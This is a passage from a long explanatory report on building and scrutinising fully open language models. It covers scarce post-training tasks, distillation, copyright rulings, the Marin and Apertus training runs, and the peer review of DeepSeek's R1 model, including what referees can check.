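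Many of the survivors were faulty too. OpenAI later hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two-thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken. If the tasks outside the review were of similar quality, the number of sound tasks in the original set would be about

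$$2{,}294\times\frac{500}{1{,}699}\times\frac{5}{6}\approx 560$$

or one for every 160 proposed changes. In most other fields, nobody recorded the starting conditions or wrote a test for success, so a team would have to create the tasks from scratch. Hall compares the work to manufacturing.

Feuer reports that other new AI companies get around the shortage by buying closed datasets from brokers. A public project that did this would probably have to keep the data secret, so its model would be open-weight at best. Marin chose not to buy closed datasets, and Snowball still roughly matched GPT-OSS. The shortage will matter more for models that carry out long tasks on a computer, which are the models whose dangers most need study. Apertus 1.5 had 3.7 million text examples for the first stage of post-training, but only about 30,000 were conversations with three or more turns.

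A public funder could help by paying for tasks on the condition that anyone may use them. This would probably do more for open models than spending the same amount on more GPUs, since every later project could reuse the tasks.

### Learning from other developers' models

Many teams fill the gap with text written by stronger models. Arcee trained Trinity Large partly on such synthetic text, and fully open projects rely on it too.

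Xu and colleagues used it to teach Apertus 1.5 to reason. They first trained a trial version of the smaller model and let it attempt each problem eight times. If every attempt failed, they added a worked solution, checked for correctness, to the training data. In the largest math collection, the trial version failed all eight attempts on 88% of the problems. The worked solutions came from public datasets and from open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6. In trials, the solutions raised math scores by 7 to 18 points when the model reasoned step by step, but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points.

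Olmo's training data also depended on other developers' models. According to the blog post *Open and Shut*, it included math pages that Meta's Llama had helped select, math problems written by Qwen, and reasoning written by GPT-4. *Open and Shut* asks whether a model can still count as fully open if a closed model wrote some of its data. The post doesn't take a purist position, and neither answer is obviously right. Anyone can read the text GPT-4 wrote, but nobody outside OpenAI can find out how the model came to write it.

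Using Llama to select pages only affects which human writing the new model is trained on, whereas a model trained on reasoning from GPT-4 learns to imitate that reasoning. For a model meant to check companies' safety claims, relying on another model is most awkward in safety training. One of the safety datasets considered for Apertus 1.5 contained responses that refused harmless requests and sometimes answered dangerous ones, so the team replaced them with new responses from a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and had a Qwen model check them. If Apertus and an OpenAI model now refuse the same request, a reviewer can't treat the agreement as independent evidence that refusing is right.

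Full openness makes this problem manageable. The Apertus team lists its datasets and has published the model from before post-training, so another group could start from that model and write its own safety examples.

Terms of use create a separate risk. OpenAI's terms, for example, have barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A university that violated such a term could lose access to the service or face a claim for breach of contract, even if it broke no copyright law. Open-weight models with permissive licenses avoid most of this risk, so public projects have good reason to prefer them for generating training data. The rules could become stricter. *Open and Shut* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to ban "industrial-scale distillation", meaning large-scale training on another model's output.

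### What copyright law allows

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges decide what qualifies case by case. Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed sales of their books. He added that authors with better evidence could often win. Neither decision binds other courts, and *Open and Shut* still describes the law as confusing and unsettled.

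These rulings help companies more than open projects. Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning partly because the company hadn't passed the copies on. A university that posted the same scans online for reviewers would be distributing them. Fair use may therefore protect training on a book but not publishing the training data.

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, research organizations may copy works they can lawfully access to analyze them for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. The organizations may also keep the copies in secure storage to verify their results. Other users may copy works for analysis unless the owner has reserved the right, and owners of online material must do so in a machine-readable form. A European university could therefore argue that it may use more text than Apertus did and let reviewers inspect it in a secure room. But it couldn't publish the text, and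 the argument would be weaker if it released the model for commercial use.

These exceptions may not cover what a model memorizes. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over German song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. It held that memorizing the lyrics in a model's parameters counts as copying, and that the exception for text analysis doesn't cover this copying. Goldfish loss works least well on text that appears in slightly different layouts, as lyrics do across many websites.

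Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of new general-purpose models to respect opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. Both duties apply to open-source models too. Xu and colleagues say that the first Apertus release included documentation based on the official template. For a closed model, reviewers can learn from such a summary which large datasets and websites the developer used, but not whether a particular test question was in the training data.

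## Staffing and running the training

Besides machines and data, a team needs people who can keep hundreds or thousands of chips working on one calculation for months. Marin, the project behind Snowball and the 535-billion-parameter model, began with one full-time engineer and now has ten. Apertus lists about a hundred people, roughly three-quarters of them at two Swiss universities. Marin's history better shows how a small team learns to do this work, because the project carried out its worst training run in public and then changed its methods.

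### Two improvised models

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024. They wanted to build a fully open model as good as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Google lent them 512 cores of its TPU chips to do it. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat Llama on 16 of 19 tests, according to Hall.

The team planned little of that run in advance. According to Marin's retrospective on the model, they made decisions as timelines changed and new data became available. Late in training, they used two "cooldowns", stretches in which the program makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, usually while training on better data. The second ran from 11.1 to 12.75 trillion tokens and included datasets released since the first. This flexibility probably improved the model, but it made the run hard to learn from because nobody could tell how much any one change had helped.

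Marin then used nearly the same recipe for a model with 32 billion parameters, on chips that Google could reclaim at short notice. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that on most days just one person kept the run going, whereas large model releases typically have hundreds of authors. The post presents this as encouraging for small teams, but Hall later concluded that one full-time person was not enough.

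A model's loss, or prediction error, should fall smoothly during training. Between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of all the parameters), Marin's loss became unstable and kept jumping upward. Such spikes can ruin a run because a large error can cause a large adjustment, which can make the next error even larger.

The team's main fix was to attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and multiplies one token's query by the other tokens' keys to decide how much weight each should get. If these numbers grow during training, the products become huge and nearly all the weight goes to a single token. The team added QK norm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before they are compared. It also moved the run to older but more stable TPUs, and the model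 finished training.

Hall writes that by then Marin had more or less reached the limit of what one full-time person could do with borrowed infrastructure. Jeff Hammerbacher offered to take the project into Open Athena, the non-profit he runs. He and three others had founded it in 2024 to bring frontier AI to academia. Within about a year of the move, Marin had ten full-time staff.

### Predicting a run before it starts

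The larger team's first priority was to stop guessing. To do that, it used scaling ladders, comparing the final loss of each small model with its training compute. A common form of the resulting curve is

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L is the final loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the team used. The team finds E, A and α by fitting the curve to the small runs, then uses the curve to predict the loss for the amount of compute it plans to use.

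This only works if the small models and the large one follow the same recipe, including sensible settings for their size. The most delicate setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The team had guessed settings for its 32-billion-parameter model, but for the 535-billion-parameter one Dial gives a formula fitted to earlier experiments:

$$\eta=0.0876\,D^{-0.346}\,h^{-0.345}\sqrt{B}$$

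Here η is the learning rate for some parts of the model, and the other parts use a fixed multiple of it. D is the number of training tokens, h is the model's width, and B is the number of tokens in each step. Doubling either D or h lowers η by about 21%.

Marin tried the approach on Delphi, a family of dense models inspired by Pythia. According to Hall, it predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2% from runs that used 300 times less compute. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a second set of fitted curves that converts these loss forecasts into expected scores on benchmarks such as MMLU. This matters because loss measures how well a model predicts text, while users care about what the model can do.

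The next test was a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, a different design from Delphi's. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team published a forecast loss of 2.252 before the run and that the model achieved a lower loss. Hall puts the difference at under 1%. Snowball also came within 1% of its target, and Dial reports that neither run had a loss spike.

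One percent sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly with compute that the error is larger than it looks. Suppose that E is 1.7 and α is 0.15, close to the values that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 for an earlier family of models. To lower the loss by 1% from 2.252, a team would need to multiply its compute by

$$\left(\frac{2.252-1.7}{2.229-1.7}\right)^{1/0.15}\approx1.3$$

A forecast error of 1% is therefore as large as the change in the result from using 30% more compute. An error of 0.2%, like Delphi's, corresponds to only about 5% more compute. Forecasts this accurate can show early that a run has gone wrong, but they are less useful for choosing between two designs of similar efficiency.

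### What the ladder caught, and what it missed

The models in the ladder for the 535-billion-parameter run ranged from 1.6 billion parameters to 27.7 billion, and the largest had about 1.2 billion active parameters, according to 虎嗅网. As the team lengthened these small runs, the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the parameters change, rose above 4. Further tests showed that training could eventually fail altogether under some settings.

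The cause lay in the model's last calculation. For every possible next token i, the model produces a raw score z_i, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the scores from drifting upward together. Eventually they become too large for the chips to handle accurately. Marin's training method already fixed the size of the last layer's parameters, but Dial found that the numbers going into that layer could still grow. The team added a small penalty, known as z-loss, which in its standard form is

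$$10^{-4}\left(\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}\right)^{2}$$

The team also learned from the ladder what a healthy run looks like. In some small models, the gradient norm rose for the first 40% of training and then fell as the learning rate came down, so the same pattern in the large run would have been no reason to stop it.

But the final model had about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in the ladder, and it would run on unfamiliar hardware. The team had to move all its software from Google's TPUs to Nvidia GPUs, which it received on 15 July 2026. Dial worried most about problems nobody had thought to look for, so he spent the month before launch running as much as possible on the new machines and reading plots by hand.

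This uncovered a calculation error that, in about one run in ten, made the size of the last layer collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. At 46.1 million tokens per step, the full run would take about 390,000 steps, so an affected run could have hit the error about 39 times. Dial also found that one part of the model was much closer to failure than it appeared. At the planned learning rate, its largest gradient spike was about six times the typical size. The largest spike grew to 60 times the typical size when the rate was 20% higher, and to 700 times when it was 40% higher. Testing only at the planned rate would have missed this problem. The team changed how it trained that part.

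Longer passages caused a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models. The experts sit on different GPUs, and each can take a limited number of tokens per step. Tokens above the limit skip that expert. In earlier experiments, lengthening passages from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens raised the share of skipped tokens from about 7% to about 40%, because each step contained fewer separate texts and the load on the experts became less even. The team started the large run with 4,000-token passages and a new way of moving tokens between GPUs, which kept the share near 3%. It lengthened the passages later in two stages.

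The team also planned to shorten the run, and adjust the learning rate and data to fit, if hardware faults or low speed caused too much delay in the first quarter of training.

According to Dial, the team had to decide each week before launch whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by December than starting at once. He argues that a model meant to approach the frontier loses value gradually as its quality drops, whereas one meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it is the best. Marin could therefore accept slightly lower efficiency for a better chance of finishing. A public project aiming for parity would have less room for such caution.

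### Training in public

Before each experiment, Marin opens a public GitHub page stating the goal and hypothesis. It then posts the code, and outsiders can comment on it. Anyone can watch the measurements live during the run, and the records of failed experiments stay online.

Other teams had published live logs before, including the BLOOM team in 2022, which also reported system failures and how it fixed them. Publishing a numerical forecast as well makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. It also helps with the selective reporting described earlier, since a developer who has announced a run cannot quietly leave it out. Someone still has to check the logs, though, and few people have the time and skill to read months of them.

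The forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model was a score on Paloma, a standard benchmark of how well a model predicts text, and was based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena said that the team would keep improving the model during training and called the forecast a lower bound on performance, which makes it a weaker test of the method. Dial's chart of the run marks two changes to the data mixture, the longer passages, and a change in how GPUs exchange tokens. If the finished model beats the forecast, that won't show whether the fitted curve was accurate or too pessimistic, because the changes may have helped. A new forecast after each change would have been more informative.

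About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was matching the predictions and was "almost boringly well" behaved. Pretraining then finished nearly four weeks early. This is good evidence that the engineering worked, but little evidence of how accurate the forecast was. Outsiders can check the forecast against the logs, since both are public.

The run also put little strain on the staff. The system recovered automatically when hardware failed, and the engineers on call never needed a pager. Hall was away for the weeks before launch, first on a family vacation and then sick with chikungunya. A year earlier, when Marin had one full-time employee, he couldn't take a proper vacation. A university group that depends on one skilled person is at risk whenever that person falls ill or graduates.

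### Apertus and the university team

Apertus involved many more people than Marin. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list a core team of 17, 3 leads, 70 contributors and 12 advisors. The leads and the entire core team were at EPFL or ETH Zurich. Thirteen contributors came from the supercomputing center CSCS, and two advisors came from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. A university can draw on many kinds of expertise this way without hiring everyone. Most of the people listed presumably had other work too, so the count doesn't show that Apertus needed ten times Marin's staff.

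The arrangement's weakness is turnover. By version 1.5, the core team had grown to 23 people and the full list to about 130, according to Xu and colleagues. Of the original 17, only six were still in the core team, two were listed as contributors, and nine weren't listed. Some may have graduated or moved to other projects, which is normal at a university, but a company would be alarmed to lose half of a team like this within about a year. The three leads stayed the same, which gave the project some continuity.

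The first run used up to 4,096 GPUs, more than five times as many as Marin's largest. The team was also more willing than Marin to try new ideas at full scale, including a recently developed activation function (the simple calculation applied between layers) and a new optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments). Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit these and other changes with helping keep training stable. They had tested their design on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and in a short replication of Ai2's OLMo 2.

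Much of the Apertus team's engineering work came from sharing a scientific supercomputer, with the time limits and restarts described earlier. The engineering section of the first report is largely about this work, including system-level fixes, keeping software containers stable, and saving and restarting. Marin's engineers had GPUs to themselves and could spend more time on the model.

Energy was a minor expense by comparison. If each chip drew 560 watts, 90 days on 4,096 of them would use

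$$4{,}096\times0.56\ \text{kW}\times2{,}160\ \text{hours}\approx5\ \text{million kWh}$$

At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $750,000, less than 3% of the list price of the same GPU time. The estimate leaves out cooling and the experiments before the run.

For version 1.5, the Apertus team avoided much new engineering by continuing to train its existing models, the smaller on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion more. It wanted the models to understand images and audio. Many developers attach a separate program to process these, which complicates training. The Apertus team instead converted every image and recording into tokens once, in advance, so its text-training software could handle them with few changes. In the first stage with images and audio, each GPU processed 5,474 tokens per second, within the range of 5,300 to 5,500 measured in text-only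 trials.

### Why post-training is harder to organize

Feuer likens pretraining to a marathon and post-training to a hedge maze. In pretraining, a team can track one number against a forecast. Post-training has many goals at once, and progress on one can undo progress on another.

The team used four techniques to make the 14 models in Snowball's lineage: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check; a preference method, which adjusts the model's choice of a single token; and model merging, which combines the parameters of several models into one. Each generation improved on the last overall, but most of the models got worse on at least some tests, so a team that judged models by one benchmark could easily have kept the wrong one. Marin's published testing rules guard against this and let outsiders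 audit the choices.

The open software for reinforcement learning is also less mature than what the leading companies use, according to Feuer. The model, its tools and the grader all have to work together, and each can delay the others or fail without warning. Other AI start-ups hired large engineering teams to build private versions of this software, and sometimes released weaker ones to the public. Marin built its own from the open tools SkyRL and Harbor, and also had to cope with the data shortage that Hall describes.

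Apertus 1.5 needed supervised fine-tuning, a second round of fine-tuning for long texts, reinforcement learning, and then training on preferences between answers. Only the smaller of the two models had a final stage based on the project's published charter of values. Xu and colleagues released the model from each stage, so other researchers can see at which stage a behavior appeared.

Post-training expertise is scarce even for rich companies. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) argues that Meta spent billions of dollars on a new team and still hadn't matched Anthropic and OpenAI at post-training. This is one journalist's judgment of a newly released model, but it suggests that money alone doesn't buy this skill quickly. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly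 becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023. He thinks a lot of funding and commitment could solve this. He also notes that the open research literature has large gaps, which gives academics something to work on.

One advantage of post-training for universities is that researchers can divide it up. Snowball was the first Marin model to which people outside Stanford and Open Athena contributed substantially. Harshit Varma of UC Berkeley used a new form of fine-tuning to make it better at working in a computer terminal. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Center trained it to correct its own mistakes, and Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement learning software and a version specialized in coding. Each of these contributions is about the size of a student project. Snowball also has only 2 billion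 active parameters, so such experiments take much less compute than they would on the 535-billion-parameter model, where they would be much harder to run.

### Pay and credit

Universities can't match the salaries that companies offer people with these skills. The most extreme offers are far larger than the gap of $1.5 million a year mentioned earlier for the best-paid scientists in industry. In 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to Williams. The same summer, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a PhD at the University of Washington and had worked at Ai2. Such offers are very rare and aren't a good guide to what an ordinary engineer earns. But a fully open project may have only a few people who have run post-training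 at scale, and companies want those people most.

A public project can offer other things, such as the freedom to publish and clear credit for the work. Hall complains that the field increasingly credits models to organizations, or to author lists so long that readers can't tell who did what. In his launch note, he credits individuals with specific work. Larry Dial led the model design and training recipe. Will Held found most of the 20 trillion tokens of source data and ran the experiments that determined the mixture. Isaac Hodes tracked the questions the team had to answer before launch. Mark Muchane, who had joined only weeks earlier, worked on the data and on low-level GPU code.

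The Apertus reports list authors alphabetically within each group, and version 1.5 reverses the order. Researchers therefore cite the first report under Hernández-Cano's name and the second under Xu's, regardless of who contributed most. Both reports describe contributions in an appendix, but readers have to look it up. Hiring and tenure committees usually want to know what a candidate achieved independently, so this is awkward for young academics, who may spend months keeping a training run going and get one line in a list of a hundred names.

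Apertus partly solved this by letting people publish parts of the work separately. The first report lists 20 related papers on subjects such as the optimizer, the activation function and website opt-outs. A doctoral student can build a thesis from papers like these. But this arrangement rewards new methods more than maintenance, so engineers who keep the software working need jobs that don't depend on writing papers. Rewarding new methods may also tempt a team to try a member's idea in an expensive run when an established method would be safer.

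Marin's engineers have such jobs, but at Open Athena rather than at Stanford. Liang is still a Stanford professor, though he also co-founded Together AI, a company that provides computing for open models. Whether Marin still counts as academic depends on the reason for asking. For outside scrutiny, the employer matters less than the openness of the work, and Marin's records are more open than most university research. Apertus is a better example of what universities can do with their own staff. Marin began at a university with excellent researchers and free chips, and still had to leave to get a team of ten. A university that wanted to keep such a team would have to create well-paid, lasting engineering posts and fund them between grants.

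## Putting a model through peer review

Marin's logs are public, but no one is required to read them. In peer review, a journal editor asks independent experts, called referees, to read a paper, and can refuse to publish it until the authors answer the referees' questions.

The best-documented example so far comes from a company. In January 2025, DeepSeek posted a preprint (a paper made public before review) about its reasoning model R1, and *Nature* published the reviewed version on 17 September. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had already appeared in 2020 at NeurIPS, a conference that reviews its papers, and in 2024 the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a Google paper on fine-tuning very large models. Scientific American was therefore too generous when it described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. R1 was unusual because it was already so popular,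 and because its developer submitted it to a general science journal.

In an accompanying editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), *Nature* argued that peer review is good for AI models and invited other developers to submit theirs. The main benefit is that a referee can ask for what is missing, whereas a company's report contains only what the company chose to include. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told *Scientific American* that it is very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks unless developers share much of their process.

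Outsiders can also read the referees' reports on DeepSeek's paper and the authors' replies. Nature (2025) announced that it would publish these for every research paper submitted from 16 June 2025. DeepSeek probably submitted its paper before that date, but authors could already opt in, and DeepSeek evidently did.

### What changed in the paper

The referees got DeepSeek to describe R1 less like a person and to explain more about its training data and safety. Most of the added detail is in the supplement to DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which also gave the training cost for the first time.

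The supplement lists about 146,000 prompts for reinforcement learning: 26,000 in math, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 on general topics. The team also fine-tuned the model on 804,745 examples, about three-quarters of them math or code. The supplement reports that 46.5% of the science questions concern chemistry, but not where the questions came from.

Referees don't check every number, and some inconsistencies remained after review. A table lists 17,000 coding prompts in total, while the text lists 17,000 contest problems plus 8,000 bug-fixing tasks. The team also says the final stage of training took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", though four days is 96 hours. These slips hardly affect the findings.

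The change in wording matters more. R1 reasons at length before it answers, in phrases that sound like a person thinking aloud. The team now warns that this style may win "unwarranted trust" and that it mainly reflects choices by DeepSeek's engineers. Human annotators rewrote early reasoning examples in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more examples to match.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the referees, still thinks the descriptions of R1 are too human. He told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, but that nobody yet understands how such models work internally. R1's training rewards every token in a response whose final answer is correct, including any dead ends, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model reached it by the steps it printed.

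The supplement also has about ten pages on safety, covering standard tests, DeepSeek's own tests, performance in different languages and resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Elsewhere, the team reports a failed experiment in which a second model scored R1's answers for helpfulness. As training raised this score, performance on programming contests fell. Companies rarely publicize such failures, and other teams can learn from them.

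### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

Soon after R1's release, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on text from OpenAI's models. If so, abilities that the paper credits to trial and error may have come partly from those models.

DeepSeek told the referees that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. In the supplement, the team says it pretrained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It concedes that some of those pages contained a "significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models, but says it did not intentionally add such text in the last phase of pretraining.

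Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall said that although he couldn't be completely sure, other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggest it works well enough without OpenAI's examples. Those attempts are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but they can't rule out that it did.

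The replications also leave open where the base model got its abilities. In R1's training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a score:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and G is the number of attempts. For math problems, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and attempts with a negative A_i less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

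The base model must therefore be able to solve some problems already. If its chance of solving a problem on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is 15% when p is 1% and 81% when p is 10%. V3-Base already guessed well, and Science News notes that this could be partly because its web data may have included text from other companies' models. A replication that starts from a similarly strong base model with secret training data can't rule this out.

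A referee with the pretraining data could search it for OpenAI's answers and estimate how common they were. But DeepSeek could have left out the files containing them, and detecting that might require retraining the model. The company whose model was copied may have better evidence, because it can see who used its service. In a 2026 post listed in Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million conversations with its models through over 24,000 fake accounts. Referees don't have that kind of record, though the accusation is not evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1.

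### How well the criticism holds up

An AI governance researcher published a critique of the R1 paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained why in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The researcher admires R1's technical achievement but objects that DeepSeek disclosed too little about its data, used only static tests to evaluate safety and didn't discuss who is responsible when the model causes harm.

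The strongest complaint is about data. The researcher found only one sentence about training data in the main text. The supplement gives many counts but says little about how DeepSeek collected the data, what biases it contains or whether copyright covers it.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) reached a similar verdict when it graded DeepSeek's disclosures, including the *Nature* supplement. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company 4 out of 15 on the opening questions, which are all about data. DeepSeek scores zero on how it acquired its data, how its web crawler works and which data it licensed. It gets a point for disclosing the sources of its synthetic data, and CRFM notes that the *Nature* paper made clearer which models were involved. Review therefore improved disclosure only slightly.

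CRFM also quotes DeepSeek's statement on a policy page that it obtains proprietary datasets through signed agreements with data providers. This is hard to reconcile with a base model trained only on web pages and e-books, though the e-books may have been licensed, or the policy may describe later models. A list of sources would have resolved this, and a referee could reasonably have insisted on one.

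The objection to static tests is only partly fair. The researcher calls the safety evaluation "very thorough", and the section on jailbreaks shows that DeepSeek considered hostile users. But a fixed set of prompts can't simulate a determined attacker who studies each refusal and tries something else. This gap is less serious than it would be for a closed model because R1 is open-weight, so outsiders can run such attacks themselves, though only after release.

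The point about responsibility is the weakest as a criticism of a scientific paper. Who should pay for harm is a matter for legislators and courts, and experts in machine learning have no special authority over it. A paper could still usefully name who will handle reports of dangerous behavior and for how long.

To fix these problems, the researcher proposes standard data documentation, ethics reviews by experts from several fields, and independent audits. Documentation seems like the best place to start, because journals could require it now and authors already have most of the information.

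### What a referee can check

How much a referee can verify depends mainly on what the developer has released. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) why closed models are a poor basis for most scientific claims.

A company may change its model between an experiment and a referee's attempt to repeat it. In one study, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognizing prime numbers changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the study.

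Users of a closed model also interact with more than the model itself. The company may add hidden instructions, web search or a filter that blocks certain answers. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, a referee can't tell whether the model learned to refuse or a separate program stopped the answer. The difference matters because someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter.

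Finally, a closed model usually returns only text, while many experiments need the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. A researcher can test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "leaves" and "water" as the stuffing. Asking the model which one makes sense is a different test, and it favors models with more training in answering questions.

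The table shows what a referee can check for different kinds of claim. The first four rows follow Michaelov and colleagues for closed and open-weight models. The rest of the table extends their reasoning to training data and fully open models.

| Claim | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did this at least once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model scores 80% on this test | Only if the same version stays available | Yes | Yes |
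| This model is better than that one | Only if the versions stay available and the company reveals or removes the added software | Yes | Yes |
| This part of the model causes the behavior | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| The test questions were not in the training data | No | No | Yes, if the released data are complete |
| This training choice caused the behavior | No | Rarely | Often, with checkpoints and small repeat runs |

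This makes it easier to show that a closed model is unsafe than to show that it is safe. One verified example is enough to show that a model can give dangerous advice. Most safety claims, such as a company's claim that its model can't give such advice, cover every possible prompt. To test a claim like that, referees would need to make many attempts to get the advice from a fixed version of the model, with and without its filters.

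Michaelov and colleagues advise reviewers to treat the unjustified use of a closed model as grounds for rejecting a paper. Applying this rule strictly would keep much of the research on the most capable models out of journals. They make exceptions for one-off demonstrations and for studies of how deployed products affect people, including the harm those products cause. These exceptions matter as much as the rule for safety research, because the public mostly uses closed models.

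### Checks that cost less than a training run

Referees won't spend millions of dollars repeating a training run, but they can check many of the claims in a paper like R1's for much less.

Rerunning a test is the easiest. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a math contest with 30 problems. Because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the team averaged 64 attempts at each problem. If R1 had an 80% chance on every problem, the standard deviation of that average would be

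$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{30\times64}}\approx0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points. With real problems, some easier than others, it would be smaller still. A referee who repeated the test the same way should usually get within about two and a half points of the published score, so a result of 74% would be a serious discrepancy. The same calculation shows that R1's lead over OpenAI's o1, which scored 79.2%, means nothing. DeepSeek took o1's score from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

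The test needs 1,920 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each, or at most 63 million tokens. A server with eight B200 GPUs that produced 2,000 tokens a second would finish in about nine hours, which would cost around $650 at the list price given earlier. A journal could easily afford this, but referees are usually unpaid and journals don't normally expect them to run experiments.

Reproducing a model's test score doesn't show whether the problems were in its training data. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test, which eliminated about six million texts in math alone. The team admits that this method misses reworded questions, and that tests released before 2024 may therefore have leaked into the data. Kambhampati says no fixed test can show whether a model is reasoning or remembering.

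Problems newer than the training data can help show how much of a model's score might come from memorization. V3-Base's data end in July 2024, after that year's AIME but before the Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad. DeepSeek-V3, the chatbot built on the same base model as R1, scored 39.2% on the AIME and 43.2% on the Chinese contest, while R1 scored 79.8% and 78.8%. R1's advantage was 40.6 points on the older contest and 35.6 on the newer one. Memorization or chance might explain the five-point difference, but memorization probably doesn't explain most of R1's advantage.

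Referees can check claims about how a model changed during training if the developer publishes checkpoints. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero, an earlier version trained without the conversational examples, hardly used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and far more after step 8,000. With checkpoints from those steps, a referee could give each one the same problems and count how often it uses "wait", rather than relying only on DeepSeek's chart.

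A referee can also repeat a method on a smaller scale. DeepSeek published the settings for a version of R1-Zero with 32 billion parameters, and it made smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning existing ones on its 800,000 or so examples. Those examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on them two or three times would take up to

$$6\times(7\times10^{9})\times(3\times4.3\times10^{9})\approx5.4\times10^{20}$$

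FLOPs. A server with eight H100s could do that in one to two days at the speed a Stanford team reached.

Open R1, Hugging Face's effort to reproduce the model, works at about this scale. Its training commands assume a single server with eight H100s, according to the project's record on Ecosyste.ms. Such runs can show that a method works, and they catch mistakes in the published instructions. They can't confirm a danger that appears only in a much larger model, so reviewers of a paper about such a danger need access to the larger model.

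### Which academic models have passed review

Pythia, EleutherAI's family of models for studying training, passed review at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023. The first OLMo paper, from Ai2, appeared in 2024 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. Both projects released their data, code and checkpoints, so reviewers could in principle have checked far more than R1's referees could.

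These reviews mainly concerned the models' value to researchers. The Pythia paper, for example, used the models to study memorization and gender bias. Neither was a review of whether a powerful model was safe to release, and neither model was near the frontier. The OLMo review also doesn't cover Olmo 3, which was trained on different data with a different recipe.

The Apertus team published both of its main reports itself, and neither seems to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. The project's 20 related papers can go through review separately, which is sensible because few referees are experts on optimizers, copyright and Swiss German at once. But referees could accept papers on individual methods without anyone having reviewed the finished model.

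Apertus is very open to scrutiny but has not passed formal review, while R1 passed review with its training data still secret. The obvious way for a university to improve on both is to submit a fully open model with a budget for referees to test it.

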